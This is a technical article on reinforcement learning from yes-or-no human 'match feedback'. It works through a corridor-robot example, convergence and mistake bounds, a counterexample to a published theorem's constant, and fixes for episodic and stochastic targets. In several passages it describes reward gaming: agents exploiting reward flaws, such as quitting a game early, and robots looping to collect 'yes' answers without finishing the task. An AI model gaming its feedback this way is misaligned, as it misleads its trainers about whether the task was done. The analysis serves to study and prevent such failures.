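# Learning a target policy from yes-or-no human feedback: what the convergence guarantees show

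## What is match feedback, and what would count as learning from it?

Match feedback is a yes-or-no signal that a person gives to a learning machine. The person answers "yes" if the action the machine just took is the one they had in mind, and "no" if it is not. Take a robot in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charging dock in cell 5. At each step the robot can move left, move right or wait. A person watching it wants it to move right until it reaches the dock and then wait there. The person never explains this, steers the robot or names the correct move. The robot gets only a "yes" or a "no" after each step, and it has to work out what to do in all five cells from these answers.

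The problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. The motive for studying it is largely practical. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, point out that most people cannot program a robot, while animal trainers teach complicated behaviour with simple positive and negative signals. The theoretical question is whether an agent that receives only such signals will learn to do what the person wants, and how soon.

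### The corridor as a decision process

Researchers model problems like this one as a Markov decision process, or MDP. The state is the robot's situation, here the cell it stands in, so the number of states S is 5. The actions are left, right and wait, so the number of actions K is 3. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. On a dry floor, moving right from cell 2 always leads to cell 3. If the wheels slip one time in ten on a wet floor, then T(3 | 2, right) = 0.9 and T(2 | 2, right) = 0.1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

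An MDP also has a reward function R(s, a), which assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so when γ = 0 only the present step's reward counts.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state; a stochastic policy π gives each action a probability π(s, a). The corridor has 3⁵ = 243 deterministic policies, and the person has one of them in mind, called the target policy π*.

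Two functions measure how good a policy is. The action-value Q^π(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], starting from state s and action a.

The value V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions that π picks in s. Suppose an engineer gives the robot 1 point for the move that brings it into the dock and nothing for any other move, with γ = 0.9 and a dry floor. A robot that always moves right enters the dock on its fourth move from cell 1, so V(1) = 0.9³ = 0.729. If it waits for one step and then always moves right, it enters the dock one step later, so Q(1, wait) = 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.656. The advantage of waiting in cell 1 is the difference Q(1, wait) − V(1), or about −0.073. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

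### The formal definition

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, write match feedback as an indicator function and call it "policy feedback":

I(s, a) = 1 if π*(s) = a, and 0 otherwise.

Replacing the reward R with I gives what we can call the match MDP. The cells, moves and slips stay the same, but the robot now earns 1 for each step that agrees with the target and 0 for each step that does not. With γ = 0.9, a robot that follows the target earns a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A robot that picks among the three moves at random agrees one time in three on average, so its expected total is about 3.3. The next section proves that no policy can beat the target in this MDP.

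Match feedback is stricter than ordinary praise. If two actions are equally good for reaching the dock, a deterministic target still includes only one of them, and the other gets a "no". The answer also depends only on the state and the action, so moving right from cell 2 gets the same "yes" on the first day and the last, however well the robot has been doing. A 0 means the person answered "no", so a missing answer from someone who has looked away does not count as a 0.

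### What a yes or a no leaves out

A demonstration gives the robot more information than a "no" does when there are more than two possible actions. If the person takes the controls in cell 2 and drives right, the robot learns the wanted action for that cell. A "no" after a move to the left leaves two of the three actions possible. With only two actions, a "no" to one is a "yes" to the other, so it tells the robot as much as a demonstration would. On a robot arm with a hundred possible commands, a "no" leaves ninety-nine.

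Demonstrations require more of the person, though. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, observe that some robots have more actuators than anyone can control through a simple interface, and that others, such as helicopters, need an expert operator. A bystander may still be able to judge the result in such cases. This argument applies only partly to match feedback, because the strict definition requires the bystander to know whether the exact command is the one the target policy picks, not just whether a manoeuvre went well.

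Demonstrations and match feedback also cover different states. A demonstrator who starts in cell 3 and drives to the dock never shows what to do in cells 1 and 2. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes how small deviations carry machines that copy demonstrations into situations the demonstrator never visited, and how the errors compound. Match feedback arrives wherever the robot is, including places it reached by mistake.

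A task reward scores outcomes. The engineer's robot might wander for thirty steps, collect its point at the dock, and then have to work out which of the moves deserved the credit. Match feedback judges each move separately, but it treats all errors alike. Waiting in cell 2 scores 0, and so would rolling down a stairwell at the left end of the corridor. Match feedback also doesn't specify the purpose of the behaviour. If someone lengthens the corridor and adds a side door, a point for reaching the dock still defines a good route, whereas the old answers concern moves in the old corridor. However, task rewards are hard to write. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases in which agents exploited a flaw in the reward function and never did the task, for instance by leaving a game early to avoid negative points.

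In preference learning, a person watches two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. The usual statistical model, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that the person prefers stretch τ₁ to τ₂ as 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁))), where R(τ) is the total reward the person implicitly assigns to a stretch. The person need not know the right move at any step and can answer seldom, whereas strict match feedback needs an answer at every step. Zhang and colleagues report a system in which feedback amounted to as little as 1% of the agent's actions. But a preference is only relative, so both stretches may be poor, and it doesn't identify the move that made the difference. Kaufmann and colleagues note that each comparison carries little information, so a learned reward model can end up based on the wrong feature of the behaviour. A "yes" in the corridor, by contrast, is an absolute judgement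 of one move in one cell.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Several theorems could justify the claim that the robot, following some learning rule, "learns the target policy", and some are much more useful than others to the person in the corridor.

The weakest guarantee is convergence in the limit. As the number of steps grows without bound, the robot's policy approaches some fixed policy, ideally π*. This guarantee doesn't limit how long learning takes, so a robot that moves at random for its first billion steps and follows π* afterwards satisfies it. Some proofs establish only that the policy settles at a point where small changes bring no improvement, and that point need not be the target. *NPO* (2025) gives only a limit argument. It codes human reactions as 0, 0.5 or 1 and moves a score part of the way towards each label. It relies on the classical theory of stochastic approximation for convergence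 and leaves explicit rates to future work.

A rate is an upper bound on the error after n steps, such as C/n or C/√n for some constant C. If C = 1, reducing the error to 0.01 takes 100 steps at the first rate and 10,000 at the second. If C = 1,000, it takes 100,000 and ten billion. Authors often leave C unspecified, or let it depend on S, K, γ or the starting policy in ways that are hard to compute. A "step" in such a theorem may also be an idealised update that uses exact averages over all states and actions, which no finite number of human answers would supply.

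Sample complexity is the number of answers after which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy has an error of at most ε. For the corridor, a result might be that after 200 answers, at least 99 robots in 100 choose wrongly on no more than 5% of steps. This is closer to what someone planning to train a robot would want to know, but it doesn't limit mistakes during those 200 steps, when the robot may bump into the wall every time. The error ε also needs a unit, which can be the chance of a wrong move in a typical cell or the discounted mismatches, meaning the expected number of wrong moves with a wrong move at step t weighted by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, steps from 50 onwards carry about half of one per cent of the total weight, so the discounted error can be small even if the robot behaves badly later on.

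Theorems about data can also show that no learner could do better than a certain error, which helps researchers decide when to stop looking for a faster algorithm. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) proves such a limit for a related problem, in which one policy learns to imitate another from feedback on its actions. For any learner and any number of rounds T, there is a one-step problem on which the error is at least of order 1/T with probability at least 1/4.

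A mistake bound caps the total number of wrong actions the learner will ever take. If the person always answers correctly, and the corridor robot remembers every answer and never repeats a move that got a "no", it makes at most two wrong moves in each cell and ten in total. The bound does not limit when the mistakes happen. A robot that always starts in cell 3 and heads for the dock may not see cell 1 until someone carries it there a year later, and it may then make its first mistake in that cell.

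Convergence, even at a known rate, does not guarantee a limit on the total number of mistakes. If a learner's chance of a wrong move at step t is 1/t, it converges, but its expected number of wrong moves reaches about 14 after a million steps and keeps growing without limit. If the chance is 1/√t, the expected number after a million steps is about 2,000.

### From praise as reward to "policy feedback"

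Early systems treated human approval as ordinary reward. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001), in *Cobot*, put a software agent into LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, and let users reward or punish it. Over five months in 2000, the agent took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, roughly one for every twenty actions. It learned the preferences of several users who had clear ones, but its average reward fell, partly because users grew bored with its behaviour and partly because satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback. Judged by total reward, the usual measure, the learning would have looked like a failure.

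In 2008, Knox and Stone proposed a different interpretation of the signal. Their framework, TAMER, removes the reward function from the MDP, on the principle that "behavior is correct if and only if the human trainer deems it correct." A TAMER agent fits a model that predicts the person's response to each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted response. Knox and Stone assume that the person has already weighed the long-term consequences, so the agent considers only the current step. In Tetris, agents trained this way cleared about 66 lines by their third game, when the best autonomous learners were still playing at random. Some of those learners, however, reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. The original TAMER program treats a signal of 0 as no feedback and skips the update, so if a trainer codes mismatches as 0, the agent learns only from matches.

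In 2013 Griffith and colleagues came closer to the yes-or-no setting with policy shaping, a method that counts the "right" and "wrong" labels for each action and assumes a fixed chance that the human errs. Zhang and colleagues classify it as a method that treats feedback as reward, while *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the labels as direct advice about the policy. The second description fits the method better, because policy shaping multiplies the agent's action probabilities by the probability that each action is a good one and never sums the labels as rewards.

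MacGlashan and colleagues then stated the general problem in the form used here, where a trainer with a target policy in mind gives feedback as the agent acts, and the agent's goal is to learn that policy. They also found in an experiment that people's feedback on the same action changed with the learner's earlier behaviour, which the definition of I(s, a) rules out. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore treats feedback as an advantage, meaning how the action compares with the agent's current behaviour.

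In 2021, Shah and colleagues studied how COACH would perform if trainers gave other kinds of feedback. They distinguished task reward, advantage and a 0-or-1 signal, which they named policy feedback and defined with a formula. They also offered a proof that a modified algorithm, E-COACH, converges under all three. For policy feedback they claim only convergence, without a rate, sample complexity or mistake bound. The proof also treats the person's answers as reward to be maximised. MacGlashan and colleagues had warned about this interpretation four years earlier, because agents that maximise human praise can find loops of behaviour that collect it without doing the task. Whether match feedback has the same problem depends on which policies earn the most reward in the match MDP.

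## Why does rewarding agreement make the target policy optimal?

If the process never ends and the target policy is deterministic, no loop of behaviour in the match MDP can earn more reward than the target policy. The proof is short, but it is harder to show how much worse a robot does on the task the person cares about when it matches the target on most but not all steps.

### The proof, and a gap of exactly 1

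A robot that follows the target earns 1 at every step, so its value from any state is

V^π*(s) = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

The reward on each step is at most 1, so no policy has a higher value than the target from any state, and the target is optimal. If another policy sometimes departs from the target in some state s, its expected first-step reward when started in s is below 1. Later steps cannot make up the difference because their rewards are also at most 1. That policy is therefore not optimal in s, so only the target is optimal in every state.

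Shah and colleagues argue in much the same way. They write a rival policy's total discounted reward as a sum in which each γ^t is multiplied by 1 or 0. If the first 0 comes at step k, the rival's total is lower than the target's by at least γ^k. This bound is for a single run. Averaged over runs, the total for a rival that first departs from the target at step k with probability p is lower by at least pγ^k. For example, a robot that shuttles between cells 3 and 2 of the corridor gets a "no" for each move left and a "yes" for each move right. Starting in cell 3 with γ = 0.9, its total is about 4.7, compared with the target's 10.

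The optimal action-value Q*(s, a) is what the robot can expect if it takes action a now and behaves optimally afterwards. Wherever the action leads, the value from there on is 1/(1 − γ), so

Q*(s, a) = I(s, a) + γ/(1 − γ).

The right action has a value of 1/(1 − γ) and every wrong action has a value of γ/(1 − γ), so the difference is 1 in every state and for every γ. For example, the values are 10 and 9 when γ = 0.9, and 100 and 99 when γ = 0.99. These values don't depend on the transition probabilities, so they are the same on a wet floor as on a dry one.

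Task rewards rarely separate actions so evenly. Under the engineer's reward, waiting for one step in cell 1 lowers the return by about 0.073. If the corridor had 50 cells, the same mistake would lower it by about 0.0006, which a learner could easily miss among its estimation errors. In the match MDP, a learner whose estimates of Q* are all off by less than ½ picks the target's action in every state. That accuracy is still demanding when γ = 0.99, because ½ is then only 0.5% of the value. At γ = 0, the target's action has value 1 and every other action has value 0, and the optimal policy is the same. TAMER, which considers only the current step, can therefore find the target from match feedback if it tries enough actions and learns from the zeros as well as the ones.

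The gap of 1 assumes perfect behaviour from the next step on, so it can be different for a half-trained robot. Suppose the robot correctly moves right in cells 1 and 2 but waits forever in cell 3. Moving right from cell 2 earns it 1 and then nothing. Moving left earns nothing at first, but the robot then makes two matching moves, in cells 1 and 2, before getting stuck. With γ = 0.9, these are worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so the wrong move earns more reward given the robot's current behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues warned about this kind of detour to collect praise, and match feedback doesn't rule it out during learning. The detour loses its advantage once the robot also behaves correctly in cells 3 to 5, so the target policy is still optimal. This doesn't establish whether a particular algorithm will get past such a stage.

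### One starting state is not enough

A policy can be optimal in the match MDP without agreeing with the target in every state, because Shah and colleagues measure value from a single starting state. Their conclusion that the optimal policy agrees with the target everywhere is therefore too strong. Suppose the robot always starts in cell 3. A policy that moves right in cells 3 and 4 and waits in cell 5 earns the full 10 and never enters cells 1 and 2. There are nine ways to choose actions for those two cells, so nine deterministic policies are optimal from cell 3, but only one of them is the target.

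This is easy to fix, either by requiring optimality from every state, as Shah and colleagues do in their general definition of an optimal policy, or by drawing the starting state at random, with a positive probability for each state. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) defines its objective as an average over a starting distribution, and cites a classical theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus that some policy is optimal from all starting states at once. In the match MDP, that policy is the target, and it is the only one that maximises the average when every state can be the starting state.

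If the robot always starts in cell 3, the ambiguity does no harm, but it matters when someone starts the robot in cell 1. A starting distribution that gives cell 1 a probability of one in a thousand removes the ambiguity in theory, but the action in that cell then has only a tiny effect on the expected reward, and a learner may take a long time to detect it.

### The shortfall counts the mismatches

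A robot that follows the target imperfectly loses 1, discounted by γ^t, for each step t on which it departs from the target. Its shortfall in the match MDP is therefore

V^π*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ Σ γ^t (1 − I(s_t, a_t)) ] = D(π),

where the learner's own policy π generates the states and actions. D(π) is the discounted mismatches. The robot that moves at random earns about 3.3 out of 10 with γ = 0.9, so its discounted mismatches are about 6.7. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns this into a weighted share of steps, here two in three.

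Because of this identity, any theorem that guarantees a learner will come within ε of the optimal value in a general MDP also guarantees at most ε discounted mismatches when applied to the match MDP.

### From mismatches to losses on a hidden task

The person usually wants something beyond agreement, such as a charged robot or a clean floor. Suppose this goal is captured by a reward R(s, a) between 0 and 1 that nobody has written down. How much reward does the robot lose by occasionally departing from the target policy?

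Imagine a robot that acts on its learned policy π for t steps and then follows the target for good. With t = 0 it is simply the target, and as t grows it turns into the learner. Moving the switch from step t to step t + 1 changes who chooses the action at step t and nothing else. The cost of that change is the value of following the target from s_t, minus the value of taking the learner's action there and following the target afterwards. Adding up these costs over all t gives

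V_R^π*(s₀) − V_R^π(s₀) = E[ Σ γ^t ( V_R^π*(s_t) − Q_R^π*(s_t, a_t) ) ],

where the subscript R means that the values count the hidden reward. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* credits this performance-difference identity to Kakade and Langford.

When the learner's action matches the target's, the term in the inner brackets is 0. When it does not, the term is at most B, the largest cost that a single wrong step can have if the robot returns to the target policy straight afterwards. Hence

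loss on the hidden task ≤ B · D(π).

Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so B is never more than 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and a 1% chance of a mismatch at each step, the expected discounted number of mismatches is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. B is at most 10, so the robot loses at most 0.1 × 10 = 1 out of a possible 10, whatever the hidden reward is.

The bound is relative to the target and holds even if the target does poorly at the hidden task. The engineer's reward is for entering the dock, so a robot that keeps leaving and returning would outscore the target, which stays put. The bound still holds when a mismatch raises the score, as it does here. If the person's own policy is poor, a robot that matches it perfectly will perform just as poorly.

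### How much one wrong step costs

B varies a great deal between tasks. Under the engineer's reward, the worst mistake is to move left from cell 4. The robot then enters the dock two steps late and earns 0.81 instead of 1, so B = 0.19, and a 1% mismatch rate lowers the return by at most 0.019. If the reward is 1 for every step the robot spends waiting in the dock, the worst mistake is to wander out of it, which loses 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. B is then 1.9, ten times larger, although the corridor and the target are the same. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) makes the general point that how well one can recover from a mistake depends on the rewards under consideration as well as on the expert.

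Without more knowledge of the task, the bound B · D(π) cannot be improved, because the loss can equal it. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for waiting at the top of a stairwell, and one wrong move sends it to the bottom, where it earns nothing from then on. Then B = 10. If the robot has a 1% chance of making that move at each step, and matches the target at the bottom, its discounted mismatches D(π) are 0.01/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 0.092. Its loss is exactly ten times that, or about 0.92.

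A similar, well-known bound applies to tasks of fixed length. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) consider a learner that departs from the expert on a share ε of the steps in its own runs. Over T steps, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u corresponds to B. They note that u is at most 1 if the cost counts only mismatches. If ε is instead the error rate in the states that the expert visits, the bound rises to T²ε because mistakes compound. With T = 100, ε = 1% and u = 3, the first bound is 3 and the second is 100, the maximum possible cost. Match feedback comes from the states that the learner visits, so it measures the error rate used in the first, tighter bound.

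Foster, Block and Misra (2024) call the same quantity the recoverability parameter, μ, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* Li and Zhang (2024) use it in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* to bound the loss after N answers from an expert who names the right action in one state at a time. Their definition subtracts in the order that suits costs, so the sign needs reversing for rewards. For H-step tasks, the loss is at most μH/N times a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. With the corridor's 243 policies, H = 50, μ = 1 and 95% confidence, 1,000 answers would bring the loss below about 0.6 out of a possible 50. This figure does not apply to match feedback, because a "yes" or "no" usually conveys less than a named action.

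In general, even a clever learner cannot avoid the extra loss that comes with a large B. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) compares small MDPs in which the expert gets back on track after one step, after k steps or never. DAgger, Ross and colleagues' interactive algorithm, has a loss of order kTε when recovery takes k steps and T²ε when the expert never recovers. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) prove that for every learner, there is some task with S states on which the expected loss after N episodes of H steps each is at least of order S·H²/N. This holds even if the learner can ask a deterministic expert for the right action in every state it visits, because some states will not have come up in training and the learner can only guess in those. Anyone who knows the right action can also work out the yes-or-no answer, so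 the same limit applies to match feedback.

### The E-COACH paper's bound and its constant

Shah and colleagues reach the hidden task by a different route. Their Theorem 2 compares two MDPs that differ only in their rewards, one with the hidden reward and the other with the person's feedback. It assumes that every policy that is optimal for the feedback is also optimal for the hidden reward. It also assumes that the learned policy π is close to an optimal policy π*, at a distance of at most δ. In this theorem δ is not a probability of failure. It bounds the sum over actions of |π*(s, a) − π(s, a)|, added up over the states that π* visits, with weight γ^t at step t. For a deterministic target, the sum in any one state is twice the chance of a mismatch. The theorem then claims

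loss on the hidden task ≤ W · δ,

where W is the larger of the best and worst values from the starting state, in absolute terms.

The proof also uses a robot that changes policy partway, but in the opposite order, following π* first and the learner's policy afterwards. Moving the switch by one step changes the value by γ^t times the sum over actions of (π*(s, a) − π(s, a)) · Q^π(s, a). The proof then replaces each Q^π(s, a) with W. But W comes from the starting state alone, and action-values at later states can be larger because the starting value discounts rewards that are still many steps away.

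A small example shows that the inequality can fail. The first state has one action, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to a second state. There the robot chooses between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 0. Both lead to a final state where the reward is always 0. Let γ = 0.4, and suppose the learner chooses wrongly half the time.

- The best value from the start is 0.4 and the worst is 0, so W = 0.4.
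- The policies differ only in the second state, which has weight 0.4. There the sum over actions is |1 − ½| + |0 − ½| = 1, so δ = 0.4.
- The claimed ceiling is W · δ = 0.16.
- The learner earns 0.4 × ½ = 0.20 on average, so its true loss is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20.

The discrepancy does not depend on a low discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the loss exceeds the claimed ceiling once seven unrewarded steps come before the choice, at about 0.239 compared with 0.229. Longer delays widen the gap, and after twenty unrewarded steps the loss is about four times the ceiling.

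The theorem holds if W is replaced with the largest absolute action-value over all states and actions. In the example, that value is 1, so the upper bound on the loss becomes 0.40. If rewards are never negative, the bound can be halved. The differences π*(s, a) − π(s, a) add up to zero in each state, so only the spread between the highest and lowest action-values matters, and the bound needs only half the sum of the absolute differences. In the example, this gives 0.20, which equals the loss.

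The error does not affect the theorem's main use. For rewards between 0 and 1, action-values never exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the loss still shrinks to zero as δ does. In the match MDP, W already equals 1/(1 − γ), and the original inequality is correct. The other limitation, which is more awkward in practice, is that Theorem 2 counts departures in the states that the target visits, whereas the person's answers come from the states that the learner visits. The robot can therefore estimate D(π) from its own record of answers, but it generally cannot estimate δ. The theorem also assumes that E-COACH makes δ small, which needs its own proof.

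### A reward built from demonstrations

A similar reward can come from watching an expert. In *Random Expert Distillation*, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019) propose a thought experiment in which the reward is 1 for any state-action pair that a deterministic expert would produce and 0 otherwise. They say that an agent trained on this reward could imitate the expert exactly, but don't prove it. In *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Ciosek (2021) proves this for the realistic case in which the reward is 1 only for pairs that appear in a finite record of demonstrations. The reward is stationary, meaning it stays fixed while the agent learns.

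Ciosek uses average reward per step without discounting, though he expects similar results with discounting. He assumes that the expert is deterministic, and that both the expert and the learner keep returning to every state without settling into a fixed cycle. The corridor's target violates the second assumption because it never leaves the dock after reaching it. A robot on an irregular patrol would satisfy it.

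The result concerns the total-variation distance between expert and learner, which is the largest difference in the long-run probability that the two give to any set of state-action pairs. This distance is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ (δ is again the permitted probability of failure), if the number of demonstrated steps is at least

max{ 800·S, 450·ln(2/δ) } · τ³/ε².

τ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the expert's state no longer depends on where it started. Under the same conditions, the learner's average reward is within ε of the expert's for every hidden reward between 0 and 1. For five states, τ = 2, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 3.2 million demonstrated steps, although five would be enough if they happened to cover all five states. Ciosek warns that the bounds can be very loose when the mixing time is long.

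One step of the proof gives a bound of the same form as B · D(π), with 1 + 4τ in place of B. If the learner misses the constructed reward on a share κ of its steps, it loses at most κ(1 + 4τ) of hidden reward per step. The disagreements split the learner's run into stretches of expert behaviour, and in each new stretch the learner loses at most 4τ before the rewards settle back to the expert's average. With τ = 2, a learner that disagrees on 1% of its steps loses at most 0.09 per step.

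Most of the 3.2 million steps serve to make it unlikely that the record omits anything the expert does often. Match feedback needs no such record. The two rewards also lead to different behaviour off the expert's path. If every demonstration in the corridor starts in cell 3, the constructed reward is 0 for all actions in cells 1 and 2, so the best policy there is to return to cell 3 quickly, which happens to be what the target does. But if the person wanted a robot in cell 1 to wait there, the constructed reward would still draw it towards the dock, while match feedback would reward it for waiting.

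Ciosek tested the idea on four simulated walking robots. Their actions are continuous, so an exact match is practically impossible, and he instead used a graded reward that falls with the squared distance to the nearest demonstrated pair. The theorem doesn't cover this version, but it did about as well as the best rival method on all four robots. For one robot, Ciosek also plotted the constructed reward against the real task reward during the first 50,000 training steps. The relation was close to linear, which fits the theory, though he checked this on only one robot.

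He calls it critical to assume that the expert is deterministic. Every MDP with a fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so no fixed reward can make a randomised expert the only optimal policy.

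## When does rewarding agreement teach something else?

The proof that the target policy earns the most reward assumes that the process never ends and that the person wants exactly one action from a finite list in each state. Without these assumptions, a robot that maximises its match reward can learn the wrong behaviour even if every answer is truthful.

### Tasks that end

Suppose the engineer saves time by ending each run as soon as the robot enters the dock in cell 5. The robot starts in cell 3. The target policy moves right twice, gets two "yes" answers and finishes, so its total is 1 + γ. Another policy moves right to cell 4, goes back to cell 3 and repeats this forever. It gets a "yes" for every move right and a "no" for every move left, so its total is

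1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²).

With γ = 0.9, the loop earns about 5.26 and the target policy earns 1.9, so a robot that maximises this reward will repeatedly approach the dock and turn away. Its policy differs from the target only in cell 4.

In cell 4, moving right gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Moving left once and then right twice gives 0 + γ + γ², which is more than 1 when γ exceeds (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Above that threshold, each further detour also increases the total reward, so the robot never finishes. The threshold is the same for a longer corridor, because a detour can increase the total only from the last cell before the dock. It is lower if a single wrong move carries the robot further back, since the robot then collects more "yes" answers on the return trip. It cannot fall below 0.5, because for smaller γ all later rewards together are worth less than the 1 lost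 by missing a match.

In general, if a run ends after L steps, the expected match reward is

E[1 + γ + … + γ^(L−1)] − D(π),

the discounted length of the run minus the discounted mismatches. In a process that never ends, the first term is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, so the robot can only gain by making fewer mismatches. When the robot can affect L, it can also gain by making the run last longer. With γ = 0.9, the loop has a discounted length of 10 and 4.74 discounted mismatches, while the target has a length of 1.9 and none.

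The loop is an example of the "positive reward cycles" that MacGlashan and colleagues warned about, citing earlier research. With ordinary praise, a generous or inconsistent trainer might create such a cycle by accident. In the corridor, the agent still gains reward by looping even though every answer is correct.

One fix is to code a match as 0 and a mismatch as −1. The expected reward is then −D(π), with no term for the length of the run. It is 0, the maximum, for the target and about −4.74 for the loop. The optimal action-value is 0 for the target's action and −1 for every other action, so the gap of 1 from the previous section also holds in tasks that end. In a process that never ends, the new coding lowers every policy's value by the same 1/(1 − γ), so their ranking stays the same.

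The engineer can get the same effect with the original coding by giving the robot a reward of 1/(1 − γ) when the run ends, as if it stayed in the dock and received "yes" answers forever. MacGlashan and colleagues mention that a later version of TAMER, which took steps beyond the current one into account, also needed special handling of the conditions that end a task.

The 0/−1 coding has drawbacks during training. Suppose a fall down the stairwell at the left end of the corridor ends the run. A half-trained robot that would otherwise make several more mistakes can then do better by rolling down the stairs, which earns it only one −1. The target policy is still optimal, but the robot may take longer to find it. For tasks that can end in a disaster such as a car crash, Wang and colleagues add a separate penalty for the ending. The coding also requires a program that records a 0 as an answer,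 and the original TAMER program does not do this.

Setting γ to 0 also fixes the problem, even with the original coding, because the robot then ignores future rewards. This has no drawback if the robot can match the target everywhere. But if its sensors cannot distinguish two cells that the target treats differently, a robot that values future rewards could learn to avoid those cells, while a robot with γ = 0 has no reason to.

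### Targets that involve chance

Suppose a patrol robot should turn left at a junction 60% of the time and right 40% of the time, so that nobody can predict its route. Each time, a person privately picks a direction with these odds and says "yes" if the robot's choice agrees. A robot that always turns left gets a "yes" 60% of the time, while one that turns left and right with the target odds gets a "yes" 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. The "yes" rate is an average of 0.6 and 0.4, weighted by how often the robot turns each way, so a robot trained to maximise it learns to always turn left, which makes its patrol completely predictable.

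When later steps count, the robot may not even learn the more likely action. Suppose that turning left brings it back to the same junction, while turning right leads to a hall where the target is deterministic and the robot can stay forever. With γ = 0.9, always turning left earns 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Turning right and then always matching the target earns 0.4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4. For any γ above 1/3, the robot turns right because the person's choices are easier to match in the hall. Setting γ to 0 makes it prefer left again. The 0/−1 coding doesn't help because this process never ends.

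The answers still contain the information the robot needs, because the probability of a "yes" after a left turn equals the target's probability of turning left. The robot can turn left many times, count the "yes" answers, and then randomise at the observed rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 738 answers are enough to put the observed rate within five percentage points of the true one with 95% probability. With K actions, the robot needs to estimate K − 1 such rates in every state.

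Another option is to subtract a penalty for being predictable. Write p(a) for the target's probability of action a in some state and π(a) for the learner's. The quantity

Σ π(a)p(a) − ½ Σ π(a)²

is highest when π equals p. At the junction, copying the target scores 0.52 − 0.26 = 0.26, and always turning left scores 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. The penalty depends on the learner's own policy, so this method escapes Ciosek's objection to using a fixed reward for randomised experts.

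A person might instead say "yes" to any action that the target ever takes. This is no better when the target is very random. Wang and colleagues note that such a target may take every action at some point, and then the reward is the same everywhere and the robot learns nothing from it.

### A teacher that reveals a probability

Estimating a probability takes hundreds of answers because each "yes" or "no" is like one coin toss. If the teacher is a computer program, such as a large language model training a smaller one, it can report the probability directly. At the junction, the learner would turn left once and receive the answer "0.6". *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (October 2026) analyses how much a learner can achieve with this kind of feedback.

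It measures error by the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a single state this is Σ π(a) log(π(a)/p(a)), and over an episode it is the expected sum of these terms along the path the learner takes. Copying the target exactly gives an error of 0, while always turning left at the junction gives log(1/0.6), or about 0.51. This measure therefore favours the exact copy, whereas the match reward favours always choosing the likelier action.

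The learner runs T episodes and then picks a policy from a finite list Π of candidates. If the teacher reveals its probabilities for all actions in every state visited, and the list includes the teacher's own policy, then an error of order b · log(|Π|/δ)/T is achievable. Here e^b is a cap on how many times more probable any candidate can make a sequence of states and actions than the teacher does. The lower bound concerns a teacher that reveals only the probability of the action taken. For large enough T, every learner then faces some problem on which its error is at least of order

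m · b · log|Π| / T, where m = min{K, |Π|, e^b},

up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1/4. With 100 actions, 1,000 candidates and b = 5, e^b is about 148, so m = 100. In the worst case, the learner would need something like a hundred times as many episodes as with the full list of probabilities.

As with match feedback, the cause is that when the learner tries an action the teacher seldom takes, the learner gets a small number and learns little about what the teacher prefers. The extra factor disappears when the teacher generates the actions and reports its probability for each, because its choices then show its preferences.

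The bound also applies when a person answers "yes" or "no" by making a fresh draw from a randomised target. A learner given the probability can generate such answers itself by tossing a coin with those odds, so the answers carry no more information than the probability. The bound does not apply to a deterministic target, because any candidate that could depart from the target would make b infinite. With such a target, the reported probability is always 1 or 0, which is exactly match feedback.

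### Several acceptable actions

Often the person doesn't mind which of several actions the robot takes. Suppose they say "yes" to any action in an acceptable set A*(s) and "no" to the rest. If the process never ends, the earlier proof applies almost unchanged. A policy is optimal from every state if and only if it always picks acceptable actions, and the gap between acceptable and unacceptable actions is still 1. However, many policies are now optimal, and the robot may settle on any of them.

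Some policies that get a "yes" at every step may be useless. In the corridor where the robot waits in the dock, if the person tolerates a pause, both "right" and "wait" are acceptable in cells 1 to 4. Then 2⁴ = 16 deterministic policies get a "yes" at every step from every cell. One of them waits in cell 1 forever. Under the engineer's reward, with γ = 0.9, always moving right from cell 1 has a value of 0.729, and always waiting has a value of 0.

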